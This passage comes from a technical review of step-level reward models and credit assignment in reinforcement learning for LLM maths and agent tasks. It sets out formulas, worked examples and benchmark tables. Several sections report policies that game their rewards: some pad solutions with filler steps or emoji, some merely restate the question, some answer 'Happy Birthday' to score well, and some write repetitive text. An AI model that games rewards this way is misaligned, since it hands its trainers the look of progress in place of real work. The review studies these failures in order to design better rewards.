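where $N$ is the largest number of steps. The limit is 0.5 for a single step and about 0.24 for ten, and a second condition lowers it further when $M$ is large. The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 1. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary, but at $\alpha = 1$ the conclusion can actually fail. Suppose every solution has four steps and errors occur only in the last one. If more than 56% of the solutions that share a sound first step fail, raising that step's error score above 0 lowers the expected loss.

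A change to the gradient helps in practice. Differentiating through the weights gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat{p}}{\partial p_t} = \frac{w_t}{\alpha}\,(\alpha + p_t - \hat{p})$$

which is negative for any prediction more than $\alpha$ below $\hat{p}$. On a failed solution, the update would then lower predictions that are already low and raise the high ones, so an early wrong guess about where the error lies would reinforce itself. Jia and colleagues treat the weights as constants in the update, which leaves just $w_t$. In a test with $\alpha = 0.2$, this raised the average $F_1$ score on ProcessBench from 62.5 to 64.3.

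For the main comparison they trained LCA on Math-Shepherd's solutions, using only the outcomes, and retrained the other methods. PQM, the ranking method, also used Math-Shepherd's step labels:

| Base model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Implicit PRM | 54.8 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PQM | 34.4 | 38.3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
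| Llama-3.2-3B | LCA | 48.4 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Implicit PRM | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LCA | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

LCA has the best average for both base models, but Jia and colleagues tuned its temperature on part of the test. They tried 20 values with the Qwen model and kept the one that scored highest on ProcessBench's MATH problems. They set the thresholds for PQM and the implicit PRM on the same problems, so those methods also had this advantage. Without MATH, LCA's lead over PQM on the Qwen model shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0, and PQM is ahead on both olympiad-level sets. The Llama result is more convincing, because they didn't tune the temperature for that model and the lead without MATH is still 6.2 points.

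Final answers are also imperfect labels for the bags. A solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning is labelled 0, so training pushes the predictions for its flawed prefixes towards 0. In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling each of 30,000 solutions from PRM800K by whether human labellers had found an error anywhere in it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these labels at $\alpha = 0.2$ reached the 64.3 mentioned above, close to the score of the same model trained on the individual step marks. The base model and the solutions differ from those in the main comparison, so cleaner labels may not account for the whole difference from 40.2.

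They then replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct", and the average fell only to 62.0. A 20% share is about the noise one would expect on MATH problems, but about half of the ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer on Omni-MATH problems contained an error. Real flawed solutions may also do more damage than random replacements, because the errors that leave the answer intact are probably of a few recurring kinds, which the PRM could learn to accept.

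## Turning prefix scores into rewards

A PRM returns one score per prefix, while the policy gradient uses one weight per step. There are several ways to convert these scores into weights, and they lead to very different training even if the PRM is perfect. To keep the PRM's errors out of the comparison, we assume it returns the exact success probabilities for the failed pencil solution: 0.50 for the prompt, then 0.60, 0.75, 0.15 and 0.00 after the four steps.

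### Adding up the scores

The simplest way is to use each score as the reward for its step. The failed solution then gets 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.15 + 0.00 = 1.50, more than a correct solution written as a single step, which gets 1. Padding also increases the total reward. If the model adds "We now have 76 pencils to share out" after step 2, the success probability stays at 0.75 and the solution gets another 0.75. A correct four-step solution that scores 0.60, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00 gets 3.30, and three such idle steps are enough to raise the failed solution's total above that, to 3.75.

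In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a policy that learned to increase its reward by adding steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with PPO and added the PRM's score for every step to the reward for a right answer. The solutions grew longer and their steps shorter, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. One solution had a return of 146.42. The PRM gave filler low scores, such as 0.13 for a step that read "nothing", but any positive score still rewards adding a step. The policy ended up less accurate than one trained on the answer check alone. A length penalty didn't solve the problem in tests with artificially padded solutions.

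They propose two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(\text{score}_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.7$, the four pencil steps get −0.10, 0, −0.55 and −0.70, and the idle step gets 0. Padding no longer increases the total reward, but step 1 now receives a penalty of 0.10 even though it improved the chance of success. The second remedy, Delta, replaces the scores with differences between neighbouring steps. It also drops the PRM's reward for the last step, which the answer check already covers.

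### Paying for changes

If the reward for a step is the change in value it produces, $V(s_k) - V(s_{k-1})$, that reward equals the step's advantage. A step that doesn't change the value gets a reward of 0, so adding such steps as padding leaves the total at −0.50.

But reinforcement learning usually weights a step by its return, not by its own reward. With $o$ for the outcome, the intermediate values cancel again:

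$$G_k = \sum_{j \ge k} \big[ V(s_j) - V(s_{j-1}) \big] = o - V(s_{k-1})$$

The weights on the steps of the failed solution are then quite different from the advantages:

| Weight on each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus a baseline of 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Scores, summed to the end | +1.50 | +0.90 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Differences, summed to the end | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.15 |
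| Difference for this step only | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.60 | −0.15 |

Summing the differences from each step onward gives step 1 −0.50, the same as it got from the outcome and a baseline. Step 2 gets an even lower value, because the solution failed after reaching a prefix with a higher score. The sums are equivalent to the outcome with a separate baseline for each prefix, which is what a critic provides. They reduce the noise somewhat, but the correct steps of a failed solution still get a penalty.

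The one-step difference gives step 1 +0.10 from the first sample, but it relies on the PRM's accuracy. If the PRM wrongly scores the first prefix 0.40, step 1 gets −0.10 in every solution that contains it, and more sampling doesn't help. With summed differences, the same error only changes the baseline for step 2, so the expected gradient is unchanged. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual choice in PPO, is a compromise between the two that multiplies each later difference by another factor of $\lambda$, a number from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, step 1 gets about +0.01.

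Recent methods still sum rewards across steps. *PAMT* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that reason before they translate. The reward for a reasoning step is the amount by which it raises the log-probability that a frozen model assigns to the reference translation. Training credits each step with its own gain plus all later gains, so the first step gets credit for the whole gain, whichever step produced it.

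### Potential-based shaping

A version of the idle step appeared in reinforcement learning long before language models. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

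Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. One assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state and adds the following to the ordinary reward, with $\gamma$ for the discount:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Riding away from the goal then subtracts as much reward as riding towards it added. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition preserves the best policies for any potential, and that any other kind of addition can change them in some environments.

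For text without a discount, the proof takes one line. Over an output with $K$ steps, the additions sum to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ \Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1}) \big] = \Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the prompt, $\Phi(s_0)$, is the same for all outputs, but the potential of the finished output can differ and so favour one output over another. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between a final state with reward 0 and potential 1,000 and another with reward 100 and potential 10. Without a discount, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent picks the state with reward 0.

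For a PRM, this rule means replacing its score for the finished solution with 0, so that only the answer check scores the finished solution. The potential $\Phi = V$ then gives exactly the differences above. If a correct solution scored 0.95 before its last step, the shaping term for that step is −0.95 and the answer check adds 1, so the step's reward is +0.05. If the PRM's final score is kept, its errors can rank a wrong solution above a right one. Suppose the PRM gives 0.9 to a convincing wrong solution and 0.3 to a clumsy right one. If the shaping rewards are doubled, the wrong solution gets 1.8 and the right one gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

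*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds up the score differences over a whole response for use in GRPO, which leaves only the score of the finished response. This avoids scoring any intermediate text, but it turns the PRM into an ORM. Since the score varies between finished responses, the theorem no longer applies. At the least, training will favor some right answers over others.

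*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, so a developer can retrain the PRM along the way. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats shaping with the value function as an ideal without formal guarantees, because the true values are unknown. That is more cautious than necessary, since a poor potential can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. *TACO* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, is cautious for a better reason, which is that GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

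Some methods use the form of the theorem for other purposes. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount depend on the length of a step. With a discount of 0.9, a step that leaves the potential at 0.75 earns 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.075, so a long step has to make some progress to avoid a negative reward. In conditional reward modeling, Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm of the running product of validities as the potential. For validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −1.20, which add up to about −1.53, the logarithm of the product 0.216. When these are the only rewards, the policy maximises the PRM's own estimate, and there is no answer check whose best policy the theorem could preserve.

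The guarantee also has a limit. As Klassen notes, shaping lowers the expected return of every action in a state by the same amount, under any policy:

$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

The advantages and the expected policy gradient therefore stay the same. Shaping is both safe and limited because it can't make the policy favour a different step, though it can make training less noisy.

### Advantages and Q-values of another policy

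In practice, the success probabilities usually come from a fixed policy $\mu$ that wrote the rollouts, while training changes the policy $\pi$. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* has two theorems about this case. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected outcome reward of $\pi$, the first rests on an identity for the expected sum of $\mu$'s advantages over outputs that $\pi$ writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[ \sum_{k} A^{\mu}(s_{k-1}, z_k) \Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

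The same cancellation applies to text, with $\Phi = V^{\mu}$. Since $J(\mu)$ is constant, the policy that maximises the summed advantages also maximises the true reward, even if $\mu$ is a poor policy.

By the second theorem, this is not true of Q-values, which for text are the levels that a rollout-trained PRM predicts. A policy that maximises the sum of $\mu$'s Q-values can fall at least 1/3 short of the maximum reward of 1. The proof uses a two-step task. The first step chooses route B or route C and earns nothing. On route B, a good second step earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. On route C, a good second step earns 2/3 and a bad one earns 1/2. The policy $\mu$ takes route B and would make the bad second step on either route.

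| Path | True reward | Sum of $\mu$'s Q-values | Sum of $\mu$'s advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, good step | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, bad step | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, good step | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, bad step | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

The Q-value of choosing B is 0 because $\mu$ never earns the reward available after B. The Q-value of choosing C is 1/2, and the sum counts that 1/2 again in the second step. So the path with the highest Q-values earns 2/3 instead of 1. Both paths have the same length, so padding does not cause this failure.

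The example also shows that one-step differences can favor the worse first step. At that step, $\mu$'s advantage is 0 for B and 1/2 for C, so a policy that weights each step by its own advantage under $\mu$ will choose C and end at 2/3. Re-estimating the advantages from the current policy after every update can correct this error, because B becomes worth 1 once the policy has learned the good second step there. If the PRM is frozen, the error remains.

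The first theorem also covers learned advantages that contain errors. Its bound on the possible loss grows with the number of steps and with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often some policy takes a step and how often that step appears in the PRM's training data. In text, each prefix is a separate state, so this ratio is enormous and the bound guarantees little about a real PRM.

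### Progress under a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, deliberately take the advantages from a different policy. They call $\mu$ the prover and weight each step by

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s, a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of the prover. The first term comes from the outcome, and a process advantage verifier (PAV) learns to predict the second. The formula uses only the step's own advantage. If one summed the advantages to the end, the identity above shows that they would merely add $\alpha(J(\pi) - J(\mu))$ to the objective, which is the outcome reward again on a different scale.

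Making the policy its own prover adds nothing either, because

$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\pi} = V^{\pi} + (1 + \alpha) A^{\pi}$$

Here $V^{\pi}$ acts as a baseline, so the expected update keeps the same direction and is scaled by $1 + \alpha$. This argument applies to exact gradients. In practice, training replaces $Q^{\pi}$ with a single noisy outcome, and a good estimate of $A^{\pi}$ could still reduce the noise.

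A very weak prover fails from every prefix, so all its advantages are close to 0. A very strong prover would repair the false division and finish the pencil problem from any of the first three prefixes, so the division also gets an advantage of about 0. The advantages must add up to the outcome minus the starting value, which is about −1 here, and nearly all of that falls on step 4, where the solution gives its answer. Rewarding a strong prover's Q-values instead of its advantages is even worse, because restating the question then earns nearly the full reward. Policies that Setlur and colleagues trained this way only rephrased the question.

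Their theorem describes useful provers more generally. For an idealised policy with exact advantages, the improvement from one small update is at least proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[ \operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\, A^{\mu}(s, a) \big] + \mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[ A^{\mu}(s, a)\, A^{\pi}(s, a) \big]$$

The first term measures how strongly the prover distinguishes between steps the policy might write. The second is negative if steps that are good for the prover tend to be bad for the policy. Neither term requires the prover to be better than the policy.

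An easy way to get a different prover is to give the policy several attempts. A best-of-$K$ prover with a perfect checker turns a success probability of $p$ into $1 - (1 - p)^K$. This changes the advantages as follows:

| Change in the policy's own success probability | $K = 1$ | $K = 4$ | $K = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil step 1: 0.50 to 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Pencil step 3: 0.75 to 0.15 | −0.60 | −0.52 | −0.01 |
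| Good first step on a hard problem: 0.02 to 0.05 | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.33 |

Giving the prover more attempts, $K$, magnifies small gains on hard problems but erases the distinctions on easy ones. The best prover therefore depends on the problem, and any fixed $K$ will suit some problems better than others.

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In beam search, a program keeps the best few prefixes, samples three next steps from each, scores the results and repeats. In their example, two prefixes have success probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. Ranking by success probability keeps two continuations of the first, at 0.70 and 0.55, and drops a step that raised the second from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding the advantage to the score keeps that step. If the search ended there, the prefix at 0.55 would be more likely to succeed, so the argument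 for adding the advantage depends on the value of keeping varied prefixes for later rounds.

With best-of-4 provers, beam search was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. Best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers did worse for the 2-billion-parameter model, and the 27-billion-parameter model gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one its own size. The reduction in computation is less clear, since Setlur and colleagues give a factor of 1.5 to 5 in their abstract and 5 to 10 in the main text. Part of any gain also comes from using beam search instead of plain sampling. They still report an eightfold reduction compared with beam search that uses success probabilities alone.

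In reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, adding the PAV raised final accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter policy needed about a sixth of the training iterations to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, although they overtook it within a few updates. Training with the PAV also left the policy's attempts more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the policy trained on outcomes alone found a correct solution less often than the model did before reinforcement learning, while the policy trained with the PAV found one more often than either.

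### Crediting the minimum

A solution with one false step is usually wrong however good the other steps are, so one can also judge it by its lowest score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, build this into the return. With $w$ for the step that has the lowest score, their method, PURE, sets

$$G_k = \begin{cases} \min(r_k, \ldots, r_K) & \text{if } k \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } k > w \end{cases}$$

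When the return is the lowest step score in the solution, the steps up to and including the worst one all get that score because they led to it, and the later steps get nothing. Adding steps that make no progress can't raise the return, which stays in the same range however long the solution is.

To keep the usual training code, PURE transforms the scores so that their ordinary sum approximates the minimum:

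$$r_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_k$$

These weights are the same kind as in learnable credit assignment, except that they are larger for low scores. At Cheng and colleagues' temperature of $T = 0.1$, the transformed pencil scores add up to 0.03 instead of 1.50. All four steps then have returns close to 0, and subtracting the average return of other solutions gives each step a similar penalty, much as an outcome reward would.

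The minimum doesn't suit success probabilities. In the correct solution with scores of 0.60, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.00, the first step has the lowest score, so steps 2 to 4 get no credit. PURE's own PRM was instead trained on PRM800K to score correctness, and it gives negative scores to wrong steps.

Cheng and colleagues compare the summation and minimum rules on a failed solution from training, which has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. Under summation, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all the calculation steps had negative returns, so the policy can raise its reward by planning and never calculating. Under the minimum rule, all nine returns were negative, and the lowest, −0.32, was at the first wrong step.

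They then trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint of each run:

| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM, plus answer check on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
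| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as the answer check, and the runs with a PRM needed about 30% of the training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. The 53.3 is less impressive than it looks because it depends on a score of 82.5 on AMC23, which has 40 problems. Over the other four benchmarks, the lead over the answer check is 0.6 points. For the other two models, there is still a lead of about 3.5 points without AMC23.

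With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below that of the untrained model. This is strong evidence against summing scores. Cheng and colleagues did not test differences between scores, so their result doesn't show that taking the minimum is better than using differences.

Scoring a solution by its minimum step score also encourages the policy to write fewer steps, because adding a step can't raise the minimum but leaving one out can. When the PRM was the only reward, the policy began to exploit this around training step 270. It answered "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the PRM gave high scores to these responses, which contained no errors. A causal PRM scores a step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider this failure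 unavoidable when this kind of PRM is the only reward. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented it.

They also found that a policy learned to write its whole solution as one very long step, as in the experiment by Gadetsky and colleagues. This happened because the baseline subtracted the average process reward once per step, so each additional step brought another deduction. Subtracting it per token removed the incentive to use fewer steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists both too few steps and meaningless repetition among the common forms of reward hacking.

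The answer check did not prevent every collapse. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards, and training ran normally until step 361, when the policy first produced long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed the check, the PRM's training data contained nothing like them, and accuracy collapsed within five updates.

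## Results and failures in reinforcement learning

The best-known case against step rewards comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained a large language model with GRPO and two simple rules. One rewards a correct final answer, and the other rewards putting the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches, although no reward depended on the correctness of its steps.

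DeepSeek also tried PRMs and ran into three difficulties. First, general reasoning doesn't divide into obvious steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek adds that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, and that its failure doesn't prove they can't work in training. The account contains no figures, so it is unclear how much the PRM helped or how much computation it required.

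The objection about reward hacking applies to learned rewards in general. DeepSeek also avoided outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. It did use a preference-based reward model for other tasks, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

The success of outcome-only training also depended on the model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while one of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs reached 72.6%. Most of the studies that argue for step rewards use policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compare them only with outcome-only GRPO, so their results don't show that step rewards are better than the best available method at that size.

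### Updating the PRM along with the policy

If retraining a PRM takes too many resources, one can train it on data that reinforcement learning already produces. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, which does this with an implicit PRM that needs only outcome labels. PRIME checks the policy's own solutions and uses them to train both the policy and the PRM, so it needs no separate reward-model training stage.

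*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how PRIME combines the two signals. PRIME computes the advantage by adding the return from the PRM's token scores to the outcome reward and subtracting a leave-one-out baseline, the average over the other solutions to the same prompt. If two of four attempts at the pencil problem succeed, a failed attempt is compared with three others, two of which succeeded. The outcome therefore contributes 0 − 2/3 = −0.67 to the weight of every token in the failed attempt, while the PRM's contribution varies by token.

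Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions. They report an average improvement of 15.1% over this fine-tuned model, while the model card, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, lists a rise from 32.2 to 48.9, or 16.7 points. The final model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which has the same base, on seven benchmarks. The Instruct model's developers used a 72-billion-parameter reward model and 2.5 million fine-tuning examples, compared with PRIME's 230,000.

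Neither comparison isolates the effect of the PRM. The first includes whatever improvement rewarding correct answers would have produced on its own. The second compares two complete training processes that also differ in their data and in the number of solutions they sampled.

PRIME works only with outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this restriction by training the implicit PRM with the DPO loss on pairs of attempts at the same task, using the policy from before the current update as the reference model. The loss depends only on each attempt's total reward, so the division among steps is as undetermined as in the original implicit PRM, although the paper presents the method as a preference model with step-wise rewards.

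### Keeping credit for the steps before the first error

Most PRM benchmarks test whether a model can find the first error, while reinforcement learning usually treats the PRM's scores as amounts of reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the PRM only for the task on which researchers test it. Their method is called Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). In a failed solution, the first step that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. The tokens before it get partial credit $\alpha$, which is 0.5 in the experiments:

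$$A_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{the solution is right} \\ \alpha & \text{the solution is wrong and } t \text{ comes before the first error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

VPPO then averages $A_t$ within each solution and subtracts the mean of these averages over the group. In the failed pencil solution, the first two steps get 0.5 and the last two get 0. If the steps are equally long and all failed attempts look like this one, the final weights depend on how many attempts succeed:

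| Share of attempts that succeed | Right solutions | Steps 1 and 2 of failed ones | Steps 3 and 4 of failed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| A quarter | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| Half | +0.38 | −0.13 | −0.63 |

When every attempt fails, GRPO provides no training signal, but VPPO still separates the sound steps from the rest. When more than a third of the attempts succeed, VPPO again gives the sound steps of failed solutions a negative weight, although a smaller one than it gives the steps after the error. For more capable policies, Liu and colleagues recommend raising these negative weights to zero.

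Of 3,000 failed solutions examined to motivate the method, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the solution. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This second finding is weaker than it sounds, because 32 continuations from each of up to 32 prefixes give the model as many as 1,024 tries. A policy with a 1-in-500 chance of success per attempt has a 94% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 tries.

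The main experiment trained three policies on MATH problems. The table shows their average accuracy, in percent, on eight mathematics benchmarks. "Average score" mixes the PRM's mean step score into the outcome reward, and "partial credit" rewards a failed solution based on the share of its steps that come before the first error. Both methods apply a single reward to the whole solution.

| Policy | GRPO | Average score | Partial credit | VPPO |
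|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO leads GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the lead comes from one benchmark, the February 2025 HMMT competition, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. Without it, the lead is about half a point. The averages use 16 answers per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. All three policies and the PRM are Qwen models.

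The result for repeated attempts is somewhat stronger. With 128 attempts per AIME problem, the 8-billion-parameter policy found a correct answer for 59.9% of the problems after VPPO and 53.3% after GRPO. The gains for the other two policies were 3.5 and 2.5 points. This fits the method's purpose, since penalising every step of a failed attempt also discourages approaches that were promising until the mistake. Liu and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about an idealised tree of reasoning steps in which correct paths are rare. If the tree has $H$ levels, learning from outcomes needs on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, while learning from sound prefixes needs about $H$, up to logarithmic factors.

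### Aligning step scores with the outcome

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, keep the size of the PRM's scores and add the outcome. Process Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO) gives every token in a segment the weight

$$A_t = \frac{\text{score}_t - 0.5}{0.289} + \big(R - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)\big)$$

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The reward $R$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, apart from a penalty for long solutions. If half the solutions in a group are right and the PRM scores the four segments of the failed pencil solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the outcome term is −1 and the segments' weights are +0.38, +0.04, −1.69 and −2.04. In a right solution the outcome term is +1, so a segment gets a negative weight only if its score is below 0.21.

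These are the accuracies on MATH500, with one answer per problem, after training on 12,000 MATH problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| GRPO with the average PRM score added | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| PRPO with the average PRM score added | 66.0 | 70.6 |

For the smaller model, PRPO beats GRPO by 3.2 points, or 16 of the 500 problems. PRPO's lead over PURE, which assigns credit by the lowest step score, is one problem. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, and the compared checkpoints come from different stages of training. For the smaller model, the checkpoints selected by early stopping came after 2 epochs for GRPO and 8 for PRPO.

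Adding the average PRM score, the simplest method in the table, gained 2.8 points over GRPO for the smaller model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the same idea lost 1.4 to 3.1 points. The policies, tests and weighting of the score differ, but the reversal is a reason for caution about gains of this size from one setup.

Results with PRPO also support DeepSeek's complaint about defining steps. PRPO starts a new segment at tokens where the policy's next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that many continuations are plausible. The smaller model reached 64.4% with this rule, 29.8% with segments of equal length, and 2.4% with random boundaries. Ding and colleagues suggest that arbitrary segments mix correct and incorrect work, so any score for the whole segment reinforces errors or punishes correct work. Because the placement of five boundaries can change the result by 62 points,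 the method needs careful testing on any new kind of text.

The time a PRM adds to each update varies a lot. Liu and colleagues estimate that their PRM made each update take about 1.1 times as long. In Ding and colleagues' setup, the PRM increased update time from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, even though it ran on eight GPUs of its own.

### Measuring prefix values with fresh rollouts

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses no learned PRM, so the policy has no PRM errors to exploit. It estimates the value of a prefix by having the current policy finish it $K$ times. The advantage of a step is the difference between the value estimates before and after it. The policy doesn't train on these rollouts. The estimates are noisy, but the expected gradient is correct for any $K$. Each update uses new rollouts from the policy that wrote the solution, so the estimates don't become outdated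 as the policy changes.

VinePPO makes this change to PPO and keeps everything else, including settings tuned for ordinary PPO. The researchers trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and several others, and reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. PPO's critic was barely better than chance at identifying the best of several next steps, which may explain why leaving the critic out hurts GRPO so little.

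All methods trained on 64 solutions per problem, but this count excludes VinePPO's extra rollouts, so elapsed time is the fairer comparison. Elapsed time depends on solution length. For a solution with ten equally long steps, eight rollouts from each of the nine unfinished prefixes generate about as much text as 36 whole solutions. That is practical for short school problems but much less so for an agent with 64 turns per task, which must also restore the state of its environment before each rollout.

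Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so most of these rollouts measure differences close to zero. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, which therefore uses rollouts to evaluate only one short segment. A language model judge compares a successful attempt with the failed ones from the same group and proposes the segment, up to four turns that may have made the difference. The current policy then runs the task to the end eight times from the state before the segment and eight times from the state after it. If the success rate is higher after the segment, ProVer adds the difference to the segment's GRPO advantage; otherwise it leaves the advantage unchanged.

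For example, if three of eight rollouts started before the segment succeed, and six of eight started after it succeed, every token the policy wrote in the segment gets an additional 0.375. The judge only selects where to measure, so a bad proposal wastes rollouts but doesn't directly determine the reward.

However, keeping only positive differences introduces a bias. Suppose a segment has no effect and the success probability is 0.25 both before and after it. The measured difference has a standard error of about 0.22, and the average bonus is about 0.09 instead of zero.

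Jung and colleagues trained two small Qwen3.5 models for 100 updates on ALFWorld's household tasks, the WebShop online store and SearchQA, where the agent looks up answers in a collection of documents. The figures are average success rates in percent:

| Method | Source of credit within an attempt | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 54.07 | 60.12 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | None | 53.60 | 59.79 |
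| SPO-chain | Rollouts at fixed boundaries | 50.45 | 60.55 |
| CriticSearch | The judge's verdict on each action | 54.26 | 62.28 |
| ProVer | Rollouts around the judge's segment | 59.43 | 64.40 |

The method in the second row uses as many additional rollouts as ProVer, so more sampling doesn't explain the gain. The judge's choice of segments also matters. With randomly chosen segments, the larger model averaged 59.7%, slightly below plain GRPO, and only 19.5% of the segments on SearchQA showed a positive difference, compared with 62.5% of those the judge chose.

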